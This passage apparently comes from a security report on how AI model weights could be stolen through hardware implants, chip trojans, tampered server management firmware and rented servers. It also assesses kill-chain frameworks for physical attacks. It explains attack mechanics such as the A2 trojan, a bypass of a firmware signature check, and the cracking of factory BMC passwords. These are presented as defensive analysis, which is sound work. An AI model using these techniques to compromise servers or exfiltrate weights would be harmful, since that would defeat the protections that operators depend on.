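In the years since the claim was made, no one has publicly produced or examined one of the alleged chips, though an independent laboratory could largely settle the question by examining one altered board. Secrecy could explain the lack of physical evidence, and an audit of some boards cannot clear every board Supermicro sold. Still, the claim remains unproven and is poor evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

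### Demonstrations on real boards

Security researchers have shown that such an implant could work. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated a circuit that sat on the data line between a Supermicro board's BMC and the memory chip holding its firmware, and could change the firmware as the BMC read it. In 2019, Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip inside a Cisco firewall. When the firewall started, the chip connected to its maintenance port and gave an outsider administrator access. His equipment cost about $200.

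Both men worked on equipment they already had, so they did not have to get an implant past a factory's inspectors. Their work supports the technical part of Bloomberg's story but does not make the rest more likely.

### Changes inside a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Some trojans are always active, while others activate only after a trigger, a rare condition that testers are unlikely to produce by accident.

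Becker et al. (2013) presented a way to make a trojan without adding circuitry. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. They changed the type of dopant in a few existing transistors and left every wire in place. An inverter, for example, normally outputs the opposite of its input, but with the wrong dopants it always outputs 1.

They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a changing value c with a secret key K:

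**r = AES(K, c)**

If a trojan fixes the AES key K at a value the attacker knows and lets only n bits of the input c vary, the generator can produce only 2ⁿ different numbers. With n set to 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough that an ordinary computer can try them all. AES output still looks random, and Becker and colleagues found that their weakened generator passed both its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests.

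A trojan like this could expose model weights. If an operator used the generator to create the key that encrypts the weights, an attacker with a copy of the encrypted files could guess the key without the altered chip having to send anything out.

Dopant changes have limits, though. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, point out that they can only rework circuits that are already there, which makes a sophisticated trigger difficult and increases the chance that ordinary testing will expose the trojan. Their own trojan, A2, adds a tiny circuit to unused space on the chip. The circuit is connected to a wire that rarely switches in normal use. Each time the wire switches, it adds a little charge to a capacitor, raising the capacitor's voltage V by:

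**ΔV = C₁ × (V₀ − V) / (C₁ + C₂)**

C₂ is the size of the main capacitor, C₁ that of a smaller one that feeds it, and V₀ the supply voltage. Suppose C₂ is nine times C₁ and V₀ is 1 volt. Ignoring leakage, the first switching event adds 0.1 volts to the main capacitor, the second adds 0.09, and the total passes 0.5 volts on the seventh. When the voltage reaches a set threshold, the circuit changes the bit the processor uses to determine whether a program has full privileges. If the switching stops, the charge leaks away and the trojan resets.

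Yang and colleagues had a processor manufactured with the A2 trojan in it. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and a range of ordinary test programs did not trigger it. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. Its trigger needed about the space of one standard cell, a ready-made block that designers use to assemble chips, whereas a version built from conventional logic would have needed 91 cells.

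The researchers knew their processor's design, but an attacker at a foundry would first have to work out which wire and which bit to use. A2 also requires the attacker to run a program on the chip. A customer renting part of a shared server could do that, but an outsider would need to get access some other way.

### Checking chips against their designs

A chip designer can photograph a finished chip and compare it with the layout sent to the foundry. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on chips from four process generations, ranging from 90 to 28 nanometers. They could not alter the finished chips, so one team made ten changes per chip to the layout files. A second team searched for the mismatches without knowing where they were. It removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and used software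 to compare the cells with the layout.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | About 34 hours | About 23 hours | About 53 hours | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. In all three misses, one working cell on the 28-nanometer chip had been replaced with another. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* called the results a reason for "cautious optimism" and suggested that a specialized microscope in a clean room would do better.

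The method would be hard to apply to an AI accelerator. The imaged area of the 28-nanometer chip was just under one square millimeter. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to image a chip of 800 square millimeters, about the size of the largest accelerators. At the same error rate, someone would have to check about 245,000 false alarms for every billion cells. Better equipment would reduce both numbers, but modern accelerators also have much smaller features than any of the four test chips.

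The designer has one advantage over a server buyer. A foundry prints circuits through masks, which work like stencils, so a change to a mask appears in every chip printed from it, and examining one chip thoroughly could be enough to find it. A buyer looking for one server altered in freight has to find that particular machine. The designer loses this advantage if the attacker makes a second set of masks for a few selected chips.

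In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to investigate why the smallest chip had been the hardest to check. They combined about 50 pictures of each type of cell to filter out dust and noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Their similarity score is the share of vias that match, so two cells with 12 matching vias out of 16 score 0.75.

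At 28 nanometers, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1, compared with one pair at 90 nanometers, one at 40 and none at 65. Most of the closest look-alikes were logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged. Sharper pictures of the same features would therefore not solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to get worse in newer generations, although they had only one set of 28-nanometer cells to study. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found no identical patterns at 55 nanometers.

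Their method caught every change in the 2023 experiment, including those the first team missed. But that experiment had replaced cells at random, and a careful attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a 28-nanometer layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. In simulation, the processor then ran every program with full privileges. They never manufactured the chip, and the trojan had no trigger, so it would be exposed as soon as an ordinary program accessed protected memory.

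Designers can make any swap visible by avoiding the look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometer design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend authenticating layout files and restricting access to them, because a single employee or hacker who can edit the files could make the swap without help from the rest of the foundry. Neither measure reveals a dopant change made during production. Some microscopy can show dopants, but the researchers expect it to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip.

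### When the attacker is the supplier

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands. According to press accounts, Israeli intelligence had used front companies to make and sell the pagers, with explosives hidden in the batteries.

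If those accounts are right, Hezbollah ordered its pagers from a seller that always intended to supply altered ones, so the attackers did not need to intercept a shipment. An interdiction team has to hide a delay and copy someone else's packaging, but a supplier under the attacker's control can apply real seals and issue accurate custody records. It can also publish the reference values that the buyer uses to check the firmware. Shipping to a false address, as Cisco did, does not protect a buyer from a malicious supplier.

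The pager attack was meant to injure people, so each device only had to explode once. Stealing weights is harder because the device has to stay hidden while it works and get information back to the attacker.

AI developers buy their main hardware from a few well-known companies, so a front company would struggle to sell them a rack of GPU servers. It might have more success selling cables, memory modules or replacement power supplies, or working as a repair contractor.

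### What an implant in an AI server could reach

An implant next to the BMC's firmware chip could take control of the BMC and, through it, possibly the operating system, as in NVIDIA's experiment. An altered memory module could record traffic to and from main memory. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic, but the 2025 attacks recovered keys from the encrypted traffic. A power supply is less useful to an attacker because it carries no data, though an altered one could measure the server's power draw.

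A trojan inside the accelerator or the main processor would be the most powerful kind, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing would not protect against it, since it relies on the same chip to enforce the isolation and sign the attestation report.

Getting a whole model out is as hard for an implant as for any other planted device, so an attacker would more likely use one to capture a key or password. The implant could hide a secret that small in ordinary traffic, or store it until the operator returns the part for repair. An attacker who runs the repair company could then read the secret directly from the part, although the operator may have changed it by then.

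The attacker may also need to send instructions to the altered chip. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier processor trojan, designed by King and colleagues, that gave an outsider complete control when the processor received a particular network packet. In an AI cluster, that packet would first have to get through the firewall.

### The cost compared with easier routes

Inserting a trojan in an AI accelerator would require specialists and access to the designer or foundry. The trojan would also be hard to direct at a particular target and to keep secret, and the target might have bought different hardware by the time the altered chips were running.

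A board implant is much cheaper, but it leaves a physical object that someone can find and photograph. Altered BMC firmware can give similar access without an extra part, and a stolen administrator password may make both unnecessary. Schneier wrote of the Supermicro story that there were easier, more effective and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. That is a good reason to expect most attackers to use a simpler method.

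A state that already has influence over a factory can alter hardware at lower cost than other attackers, and it may value a change that the owner cannot remove by reinstalling software. A weakened random number generator would suit such a state best, because it works in every server that contains the chip and needs no connection to the attacker. The state would still have to obtain the encrypted weights, probably by one of the ordinary routes.

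## Tampered firmware

Altered firmware adds no parts to the board and survives most attempts to clean a server. The BMC keeps its code, settings and accounts on its own flash chip. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) points out that reinstalling the operating system writes only to the server's disk, and that replacing the disk leaves the BMC's chip untouched.

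Security software usually runs inside the operating system, so it has limited visibility into the layers below. SecurityWeek reported a warning from CISA and the NSA that an intruder in a BMC could switch off startup protections and spread implants without alerting such software. An implant that contacts its owner over the network still sends traffic that the operator can watch, so *A Historic First*, from the firmware security vendor Eclypsium, overstates the problem when it calls network monitoring "blind" to a compromised BMC.

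The best-known malicious BMC implant is iLOBleed, which researchers found in 2021 in HPE's iLO 4 management controller. Moore says it had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed stayed in place and simulated the upgrade, which was possible because the controller reports its own version number.

iLOBleed destroyed data, but a BMC can also help steal it. Moore cites researchers who in 2019 used an iLO 4 to recover the keys of the NotPetya ransomware from the main memory of a locked server. The controller could read and write 16 megabytes of that memory at a time, with no login and no software on the server. An attacker could use the same access to look for the key that decrypts model weights. Moore found this harder on Supermicro boards, and an operator can configure a server to block it.

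### The code that starts before the operating system

A server runs many programs before its operating system loads, and the BMC's comes first.

| Code | When it starts | What an altered version might do |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | As soon as the server has mains power, even if it is switched off | Control the power, screen and startup disk, and on some models read main memory |
| Main processor's startup code (BIOS or UEFI) | When someone switches the server on | Change what loads next, or turn off Secure Boot |
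| Network card firmware | When the card gets power | Copy or redirect traffic |
| Drive firmware | When the drive gets power | Return altered files to the processor |
| Accelerator firmware | When the GPU tray gets power | Interfere with the GPUs that hold the weights |
| Operating system | Last | Anything its privileges allow, until the operator reinstalls it |

Some servers give the BMC a direct role in the later stages. Dell's BMC presents small virtual disks to the main processor, which runs their contents before any operating system loads. Moore notes that this is by design, so an attacker who controls the BMC can use the same route without finding a flaw.

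The parts can also affect the BMC. Network cards, power supplies and GPU boards share a management connection with it, and the BMC requests a description from each one. Moore found that this connection does not authenticate the parts, and that the software reading their replies could overrun its memory. A counterfeit part or second-hand card might therefore attack the BMC from inside the server. This makes an altered power supply somewhat more useful to an attacker than its lack of access to data would suggest.

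On NVIDIA's AI servers, a second controller manages the GPU tray. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw on eight-GPU Hopper systems that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to this controller too. In September 2025, GCVE listed the same kind of flaw on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. The entries list code execution and information disclosure as possible results but don't show that anyone could copy weights from GPU memory this way.

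### Four ways to change it

| Route | What the attacker needs | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reprogramming | Time with the server and a device that writes to the flash chip | A check of the firmware at every startup |
| Compromised supplier | A way to change the code before the supplier signs it | Review of the supplier's code |
| Stolen signing key | The supplier's private key and a way to install the result | Comparison with the versions the supplier released |
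| Remote exploitation | A network path to the server and a password or software flaw | An isolated management network and prompt updates |

An attacker with physical access can write directly to the chip, which avoids the signature check that a BMC performs on uploaded updates. Tampered firmware from a compromised supplier passes that check because its signature is genuine. An attacker who steals the signing key can also produce firmware that passes, without needing continued access to the supplier.

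None of the BMC cases described below involves the theft of a supplier's signing key, though some reveal careless handling of keys. Moore found that one vendor's BMC read its signature-checking key from a file that an attacker could replace. The attacker could therefore substitute their own key without needing to steal the real one.

A remote attacker can reach the BMC through the server's operating system as well as through the BMC's own network port. Many servers have an internal channel that the operating system uses to manage the BMC, and Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that this channel requires no separate password. Someone who has hacked the operating system can use the channel to take over the BMC, and may then be able to plant firmware that survives when the operator discovers the hack and reinstalls everything.

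The attacker in the running example could therefore also work over the network, by waiting until the server is running, breaking into the BMC and uploading the same altered firmware. The code in the chip could be identical in both cases, so an investigator who reads it later may be unable to tell whether the attacker altered it in freight or remotely. Update logs might help, but the altered BMC may keep those logs itself, so they may be unreliable. Checking the firmware can reveal both attacks, whereas tamper-evident seals address only the freight attack and network isolation addresses only the remote one.

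### BMC flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Severity scores in this table use the industry's ten-point CVSS scale.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Severity | What the attacker needs first | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | March 2025 | 10.0 | A connection to the BMC | Yes, by June 2025 |
| Supermicro update check, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | 6.6 and 6.4 | Administrator access to the BMC | None when CISA assessed them |
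| NVIDIA GPU-tray controller, CVE-2025-23337 | September 2025 | 6.7 | Administrator access to the BMC | None recorded |

MegaRAC is BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium found that an attacker could get full control without a password by altering part of a web request so that the BMC treated it as coming from the server itself. The Hacker News (2025) listed affected models from HPE, Asus and ASRockRack, including the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU machine built for AI work. AMI released a fix on March 11, but each server maker had to adapt it for its own products.

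On June 25, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used and set a July 16 deadline for fixing it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but Eclypsium does not identify a victim or a purpose in its account. Besides planting firmware, an attacker could use the flaw to send damaging voltages to the hardware, so theft may not have been the goal.

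The Supermicro flaws are more relevant to persistence. Before installing new firmware, the BMC combines selected parts of the file into a hash and checks it against the supplier's signature:

**valid = Verify(public key, signature, hash(selected parts))**

The weakness was that a list inside the uploaded file determined which parts were hashed. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the security company Binarly moved the genuine parts to unused space and changed the list to point to them, so the hash still matched the signature after Binarly put its own code where the BMC would run it.

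NVIDIA's researchers found the original version of this flaw, which Supermicro patched in January 2025. Binarly bypassed that patch and found a similar flaw on another board, then bypassed the fixes for both. Supermicro released further patches in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that these worked, but warned that an attacker with full control of the BMC's operating system might still bypass the new checks on one board. Supermicro kept the same signing keys throughout.

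The scores are moderate because an attacker needs administrator access first, but the flaws would be more useful to a spy than the scores indicate. Someone who has a stolen password for a day could use one of the flaws to keep access after the owner changes the password. CISA rated the technical impact of CVE-2025-7937 as "total," according to GCVE's record.

Getting that initial access is often easy. In May 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet, and 24,650 of them sent out a password hash before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). The cause is a weakness in the 2004 management protocol IPMI that researchers have known about since 2013. An attacker can test password guesses against the hash on their own computers, so the operator sees no failed logins.

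Unique factory passwords give less protection than they seem to. Supermicro's consist of ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) combinations. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reported Lava's estimate that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Two more letters would raise that to about four weeks. Lava tested two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines, and both still had factory passwords that it could recover. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

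Moore's talk in August 2026 added 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Moore examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors with language models, which used 38 billion tokens in a month, and confirmed some of the results on physical servers. Most of the flaws require a valid password to exploit, but four chains of flaws work without one.

Counting the new flaws raised the share of internet-facing devices in Moore's survey open to entry without a password from 2.0% to 22.9%. In a sample from companies' internal networks, the share rose from 8.3% to 29.2%. Network World's account of a related talk gives higher starting figures, about 8% and 12%, so the size of the increase is less certain than the final level. Neither sample measures how AI developers configure their servers, though Network World reports that some exposed devices controlled a million dollars' worth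 of GPU hardware.

Several of the flaws are in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used in Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField network processors and machines at Google, so one mistake can affect many suppliers. runZero, the company Moore co-founded, disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws on September 15 in a post by todb (2026), also titled *Lights Out*. Cisco's own controller had a separate flaw that year, with a severity of 9.8, that let an outsider change the administrator's password, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*.

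### Roots of trust, secure boot and measured boot

A software check is reliable only if nobody has altered the software that performs it. Designers therefore begin with a hardware root of trust, on which all later checks depend. This is a small component that an attacker should be unable to change, such as startup code fixed in a chip during manufacture.

In secure boot, each piece of startup code verifies the signature on the next before running it. If the signature is wrong, the machine stops booting or loads a backup. The main processor's startup code has a feature also called "Secure Boot", which checks the software that loads the operating system but does not protect against altered code in the BMC.

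Measured boot stops nothing. Each stage records a hash of the next in a protected register, often in a Trusted Platform Module:

**new value = hash(old value, hash(next code))**

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. Suppose the genuine BMC loads programs A, B and C, and an attacker alters B. The register takes a different value after B, and loading the genuine C can't restore the expected value. The chip signs the final value, which the operator can check by attestation.

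NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) set out a broader scheme for protecting firmware against unauthorized changes, detecting changes that occur anyway, and recovering from them quickly and securely. Signed updates help protect the firmware, a startup check detects changes, and a clean copy kept where the altered code can't overwrite it makes recovery possible.

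Applied to the BMC altered in freight, the mechanisms would work like this:

| Mechanism | Response to the altered BMC | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | None, because the attacker wrote directly to the chip | The attacker avoids the update process |
| Secure boot in the BMC | The BMC refuses to run the altered code | The check covers only part of the code, or the attacker has the signing key |
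| Measured boot covering the BMC | The BMC runs, but its report differs from the published value | The attacker changes the published value or obtains the key that signs reports |
| Recovery | The server restores a clean copy | Nothing detects the change, or the attacker has altered the copy too |

A root of trust that checks only part of the firmware can leave the rest open to tampering. Ivanov found that the one on Supermicro's X13SEM-F board checked only the BMC's bootloader, the first program it loads, and not the operating system kernel that came next. Binarly's altered kernel ran normally. An attacker in a freight warehouse could presumably have written such a kernel straight to the chip, with the same result. The board also used test keys for some of its startup checks.

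Secure boot and measured boot fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to use both. If an attacker steals the supplier's signing key and signs altered firmware, secure boot accepts it. Measured boot can still expose the change, because the firmware's hash matches no version the supplier released. If the attacker instead corrupts the operator's list of expected hashes, the measurements appear correct, but secure boot still rejects firmware without a valid signature.

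Signature checks and hash comparisons don't help against a compromised supplier, which can sign the altered firmware and publish its hash as the expected value. NIST recommends that buyers check a delivered device against a signed record from its maker, but that record would describe the altered version. A recovery copy from the same supplier would probably contain the change too. Someone would have to examine the code or notice what it does to find the change.

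Which machine makes the comparison also matters. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs, proposes collecting signed measurements from each part of a server and deciding whether to trust them. Either the BMC or an external service can do this. If the altered BMC does the checking, the attacker may be able to hide changes to the BMC and to other parts of the server. An external service avoids this problem, provided the BMC's measurements come from hardware that the altered firmware can't control.

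### Firmware left by previous tenants

Developers that rent servers may also receive firmware altered by a previous customer. In bare-metal rental, a cloud company gives each customer a whole physical machine and later rents it to someone else. Wiping the disks between customers removes files but doesn't undo changes to the firmware. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack called Cloudborne, in which malicious BMC firmware stayed on a rented server after the customer changed.

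A tenant normally controls the operating system, and on an unprotected server can use the internal channel to take control of the BMC. Moore says bare-metal providers disable the channel for this reason. The software that sets up rented machines can open another route to the BMC. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed that someone with permission to deploy a server through its Ironic program could bypass Ironic's access rules and send commands to the server's BMC. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 8.2 in *CVE-2026-54423* (2026).

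An attacker who tampers with the firmware of a rented server doesn't have to break into a building, intercept a shipment or compromise a factory, but can't choose the server's next customer. Suppose a provider has 2,000 identical servers and assigns 500 of them to an AI developer at random. If an attacker has previously rented and altered one of the servers, there is a 25% chance that the developer receives it. With four altered servers, the chance that the developer receives at least one is about 68%. A developer that takes over a newly built cluster doesn't face this risk, because the cluster has had no previous tenants.

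Tenants may also be able to reach one another's servers while they are still renting. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* warns that customers with separate GPU servers can share one management network, where a compromised BMC could in theory give an attacker access to the others.

A provider can greatly reduce these risks by separating tenants' management networks and rewriting the BMC firmware whenever a server changes hands. It should rewrite the firmware through hardware outside the BMC's control, since an implant like iLOBleed could fake an ordinary upgrade. The developer usually can't see whether the provider has done this, so it needs either a measurement that covers the BMC or a contractual right to inspect the provider's process.

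## How kill-chain models handle physical attacks

To steal model weights, an attacker usually must combine several steps, such as altering a server, capturing a key and copying files. A kill chain lists these steps in order so a defender can look for places to stop the attack.

The best-known kill chain for computer intrusions comes from Lockheed Martin, a US defense company. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) adapted it from a US military targeting process with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The process is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

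### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into these stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and chooses targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote-access program with code that exploits a flaw, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets this weapon to the target.
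4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software flaw, but sometimes because a user is tricked or the operating system runs it automatically.
5. Installation: the attacker installs a backdoor to keep access.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts a server on the internet, and the attacker uses the connection to operate it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, which is typically to copy data.

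Organizations at the time usually responded to an intrusion only after the attacker's code had run. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to act earlier. They argued that stopping any one stage defeats the attack. A defender who fails at one stage can therefore still stop the attack at a later one.

The case study in Lockheed Martin's kill-chain paper is a series of three malicious emails sent to people at the company in March 2009. The third contained a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft did not yet know about, so no patch could have stopped it. But the attackers had reused the backdoor from the first two emails and sent the third from the same internet address as the second. The company's defenders had studied the earlier emails, so they were able to stop the third at delivery. The case comes from the company that designed the method, so it shows that the method can work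 but not how often.

### The running example, stage by stage

The BMC altered in freight includes all seven stages, but in a different order:

| Stage, with its usual position | What happens in the example | Can the operator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (1) | The attacker learns what the operator ordered and when it will ship | Only if the attacker gets this from the operator's own computers or staff |
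| Weaponization (2) | The attacker writes altered BMC firmware and tests it on the same server model | No |
| Installation (5) | The attacker writes the firmware to the BMC's chip while the freight company holds the server | No, though a delay or damaged seal may be noticeable later |
| Delivery (3) | The freight company brings the server to the data center | Yes, but it looks like any other delivery |
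| Exploitation (4) | The server gets power and the BMC runs the altered code | Yes, if something outside the BMC checks its firmware |
| Command and control (6) | The BMC contacts the attacker | Yes, if it uses the operator's network |
| Actions on objectives (7) | The attacker captures a key or password and uses it to copy the weights | Possibly, in access records or unusual transfers |

Installation comes before delivery because the attacker works on the server before the operator has it. Exploitation needs no software flaw, because a BMC that doesn't check its firmware at startup runs whatever is on its chip. Another analyst might reasonably classify the tampering as delivery, so two organizations could record the same attack differently.

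A physical attack may have no command-and-control stage. For example, an implant could store a key until a dishonest repair technician removes the part, so the attacker never needs to connect to it. The last stage may also involve a second intrusion, because the attacker has to use the captured key or password on another machine. Hutchins and colleagues allow for this by counting movement to other systems as one of the actions on objectives.

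The number of stages the operator can see affects the chance of stopping the attack. If the defender has an independent chance p of stopping each of n stages, then:

**P(attack stopped) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose p is 20%, a figure invented for illustration. With seven stages, the defender stops 79% of attacks. If reconnaissance, weaponization and installation all happen elsewhere, four stages remain and the figure falls to 59%. If the attacker also collects the key by hand, three remain and it falls to 49%. The real figure could be lower still because the stages aren't independent. For example, an altered BMC that falsifies its own logs could defeat several checks at once.

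### Does the model assume a remote attacker?

Much of the 2011 paper describes an attacker working over the internet. Hutchins and colleagues list defenses for each stage, and nearly all are software or network tools, such as firewalls, antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems. The main exception is a "vigilant user" who notices a suspicious delivery. The list does not include guards, locks or tamper-evident seals.

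These defenses can fail even when a physical attack follows the expected stages. For example, a planted device with a cellular modem uses command and control, but its traffic bypasses the firewall that the paper lists as a defense at that stage.

The paper lists USB drives, email attachments and websites as the three delivery routes that Lockheed Martin's response team most often saw advanced attackers use between 2004 and 2010. This is good evidence that the model covers more than remote delivery, but weaker evidence that it covers an attacker on site, because an employee may unknowingly carry in an infected drive.

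Dividing an attack into stages also has physical origins. Hutchins and colleagues cite earlier work on roadside bombs that traced an attack from its funding to the explosion, and they suggest their own research may overlap with it. The bias toward remote attacks is therefore mostly in the suggested defenses, and an operator can add a seal check at delivery without changing the stages.

### Does an attack have to follow the sequence?

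A more serious difficulty is that physical attacks can skip stages that the model treats as required. Hutchins and colleagues write that intruders can pursue their objectives only "after progressing through the first six phases." But a thief who takes an unencrypted drive from a rack does not need malware, a backdoor or a remote connection, and someone who records signals from equipment in the next room may never deliver anything to the target.

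One reply is to treat the stages as functions the attacker has to perform, in whatever order suits the attack. This works for the altered BMC, where only the order changes, but not for the stolen drive, where several functions are missing.

Missing stages also weaken the model's central idea, that blocking any one stage stops the attack. Blocking command and control stops an attacker who needs it, but not one who collects the data in person. The defender has to find a stage that the particular attack requires. For a stolen drive, that might be entering the building or, if the operator encrypts the drive, getting the key.

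Later models are more flexible. The Unified Kill Chain, which the security researcher Paul Pols introduced in 2017, combines Lockheed Martin's stages with material from MITRE ATT&CK. It has 18 phases, and an attacker may skip or repeat them. ATT&CK doesn't require an attacker to pursue every goal it lists, or to pursue them in a set order. This flexibility makes physical attacks easier to describe but gives defenders less guidance about which step to block.

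### Evidence outside the operator's records

Lockheed Martin's method also depends on evidence. Defenders who detect an attack late are supposed to reconstruct its earlier stages and use what they learn to block the next attempt. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that defenders who can't reconstruct the delivery stage can't expect to stop the next attack at that stage.

In the running example, others hold much of the evidence. The freight company has the warehouse records, and the attacker has the tools used to alter the firmware.

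The same problem affects ordinary intrusions, though less severely. Lockheed Martin's analysts never saw the attackers prepare their malicious documents, but they inferred part of the process from how the attackers had encrypted the files inside. Investigators could similarly learn about an implant's maker from its code or components, if they find it.

Operators may have little chance to use what they learn from a physical attack. The 2009 defense succeeded because the same attackers returned twice within three weeks and reused their tools. An attacker who alters one shipment and gets the key may never try again. Operators could still benefit from sharing evidence, since an implant found at one company might help another recognize the same design.

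### RAND's broader kill chain

RAND uses the term "kill chain" more loosely than Lockheed Martin does. It defines the cyber kill chain as all the actions attackers take to conduct offensive cyber operations, with no fixed stages or order, and describes its 38 attack vectors as a subset of that chain.

The subset leaves out supporting steps such as reconnaissance. RAND also says the vectors are not limited to the cyber domain, so its list can include both an armed break-in and a stolen password. RAND chose not to organize the list by ATT&CK's categories because it wanted to focus on weight theft and avoid extra terminology for readers outside cybersecurity.

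RAND's approach avoids the problem of order, but it leaves the reader to connect the steps. When its experts rated a vector, they counted an attack as successful if it directly advanced the theft, even if the attacker needed other vectors to finish. Their ratings accounted for the attacker's ability to carry out any prerequisite attacks, but not whether later steps would work. A high rating for planting a device therefore doesn't mean the whole theft is likely. RAND acknowledges that assessing vectors in isolation misses attackers' ability to combine them creatively.

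### Livermore's search for a physical counterpart to ATT&CK

ATT&CK gives defenders a shared vocabulary for what attackers do at each step. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore studied for CISA whether any existing method could do the same for physical attacks. They reviewed 13 methods and interviewed people who work in security:

| Methods reviewed | What they do | Why they did not fill the gap |
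|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Catalogs cyber attackers' methods | It rarely includes physical actions |
| DISARM | Catalogs disinformation methods in a matrix like ATT&CK's | It concerns disinformation |
| An Army security manual, Defense Department building standards, a nuclear security directive and the federal process for chemical plants | Guide the protection of particular kinds of site | Each applies to one sector or type of facility |
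| CARVER, MSHARPP, a RAND vulnerability method, CISA's Infrastructure Security Tool, the indexes calculated from it, and the SAFE tool | Assess a target's value or a site's weaknesses | They focus on the target rather than the attack |
| Design Basis Threat | Describes the adversary that a site's security must withstand | It does not describe the steps of an attack |

McGrath and colleagues concluded that a physical counterpart to ATT&CK was lacking. They did not claim to have reviewed every method, but the interviews make it less likely that they missed one in wide use. They made six recommendations:

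1. Someone should create a new framework for describing physical attacks.
2. It should work together with ATT&CK, so that analysts can describe attacks with both physical and cyber steps.
3. It should apply to many kinds of facility and cover the whole attack in detail.
4. Its entries should come from observed or feasible events, with clear citations.
5. It should borrow useful features from existing methods, including ATT&CK's familiar matrix.
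6. One organization should own and maintain it.

Such a framework could also help with planning. Livermore has software that can generate hundreds or thousands of realistic cyber attack scenarios from ATT&CK and the SANS Institute's kill chain for industrial control systems. With a comparable list of physical techniques, the software could combine a break-in with a network intrusion and test a site's defenses against both.

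McGrath and colleagues sketched how ATT&CK's goals might apply to physical attacks. "Get into your network" becomes "get into your facility," and stealing passwords becomes stealing or gathering keys. They marked command and control as not applicable. That omission suits a burglary but not a planted device, so an analyst would need ATT&CK for the later part of many thefts of model weights.

They also suggested adding actions after the attack, such as escaping without being identified, which neither ATT&CK nor Lockheed Martin's model includes. For weight theft, concealment can matter as much as escape, because an operator who discovers that a key was stolen can replace it before the attacker uses it.

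### The PACT matrix

The security company slashsec later tried to meet these recommendations with *PACT* (Physical Access & Control Taxonomy), which it maintains. *PACT* divides physical attacks into 12 goals, each matched to one in ATT&CK, and slashsec says it fulfills Livermore's requirements. According to slashsec's *Physical Security Assessments*, the company also sells tests in which its staff try to break into a client's building, which gives it relevant experience but also a commercial interest in the framework.

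PACT covers break-ins in detail. slashsec's *Techniques and Procedures Overview* lists 37 main techniques, including following an employee through a door, cloning a badge and hiding in a building. The entry closest to stealing model weights is "Steal Server Hardware". Another entry covers hidden microphones and cameras, but not the kind of small computer that thieves connected to bank networks.

PACT covers only part of the 2007 robbery at C I Host in Chicago. It has entries for climbing a fire escape, using an employee's badge and taking servers, but none for beating an employee or forcing him to scan his finger. According to the chief executive, that was how the robbers got through the door.

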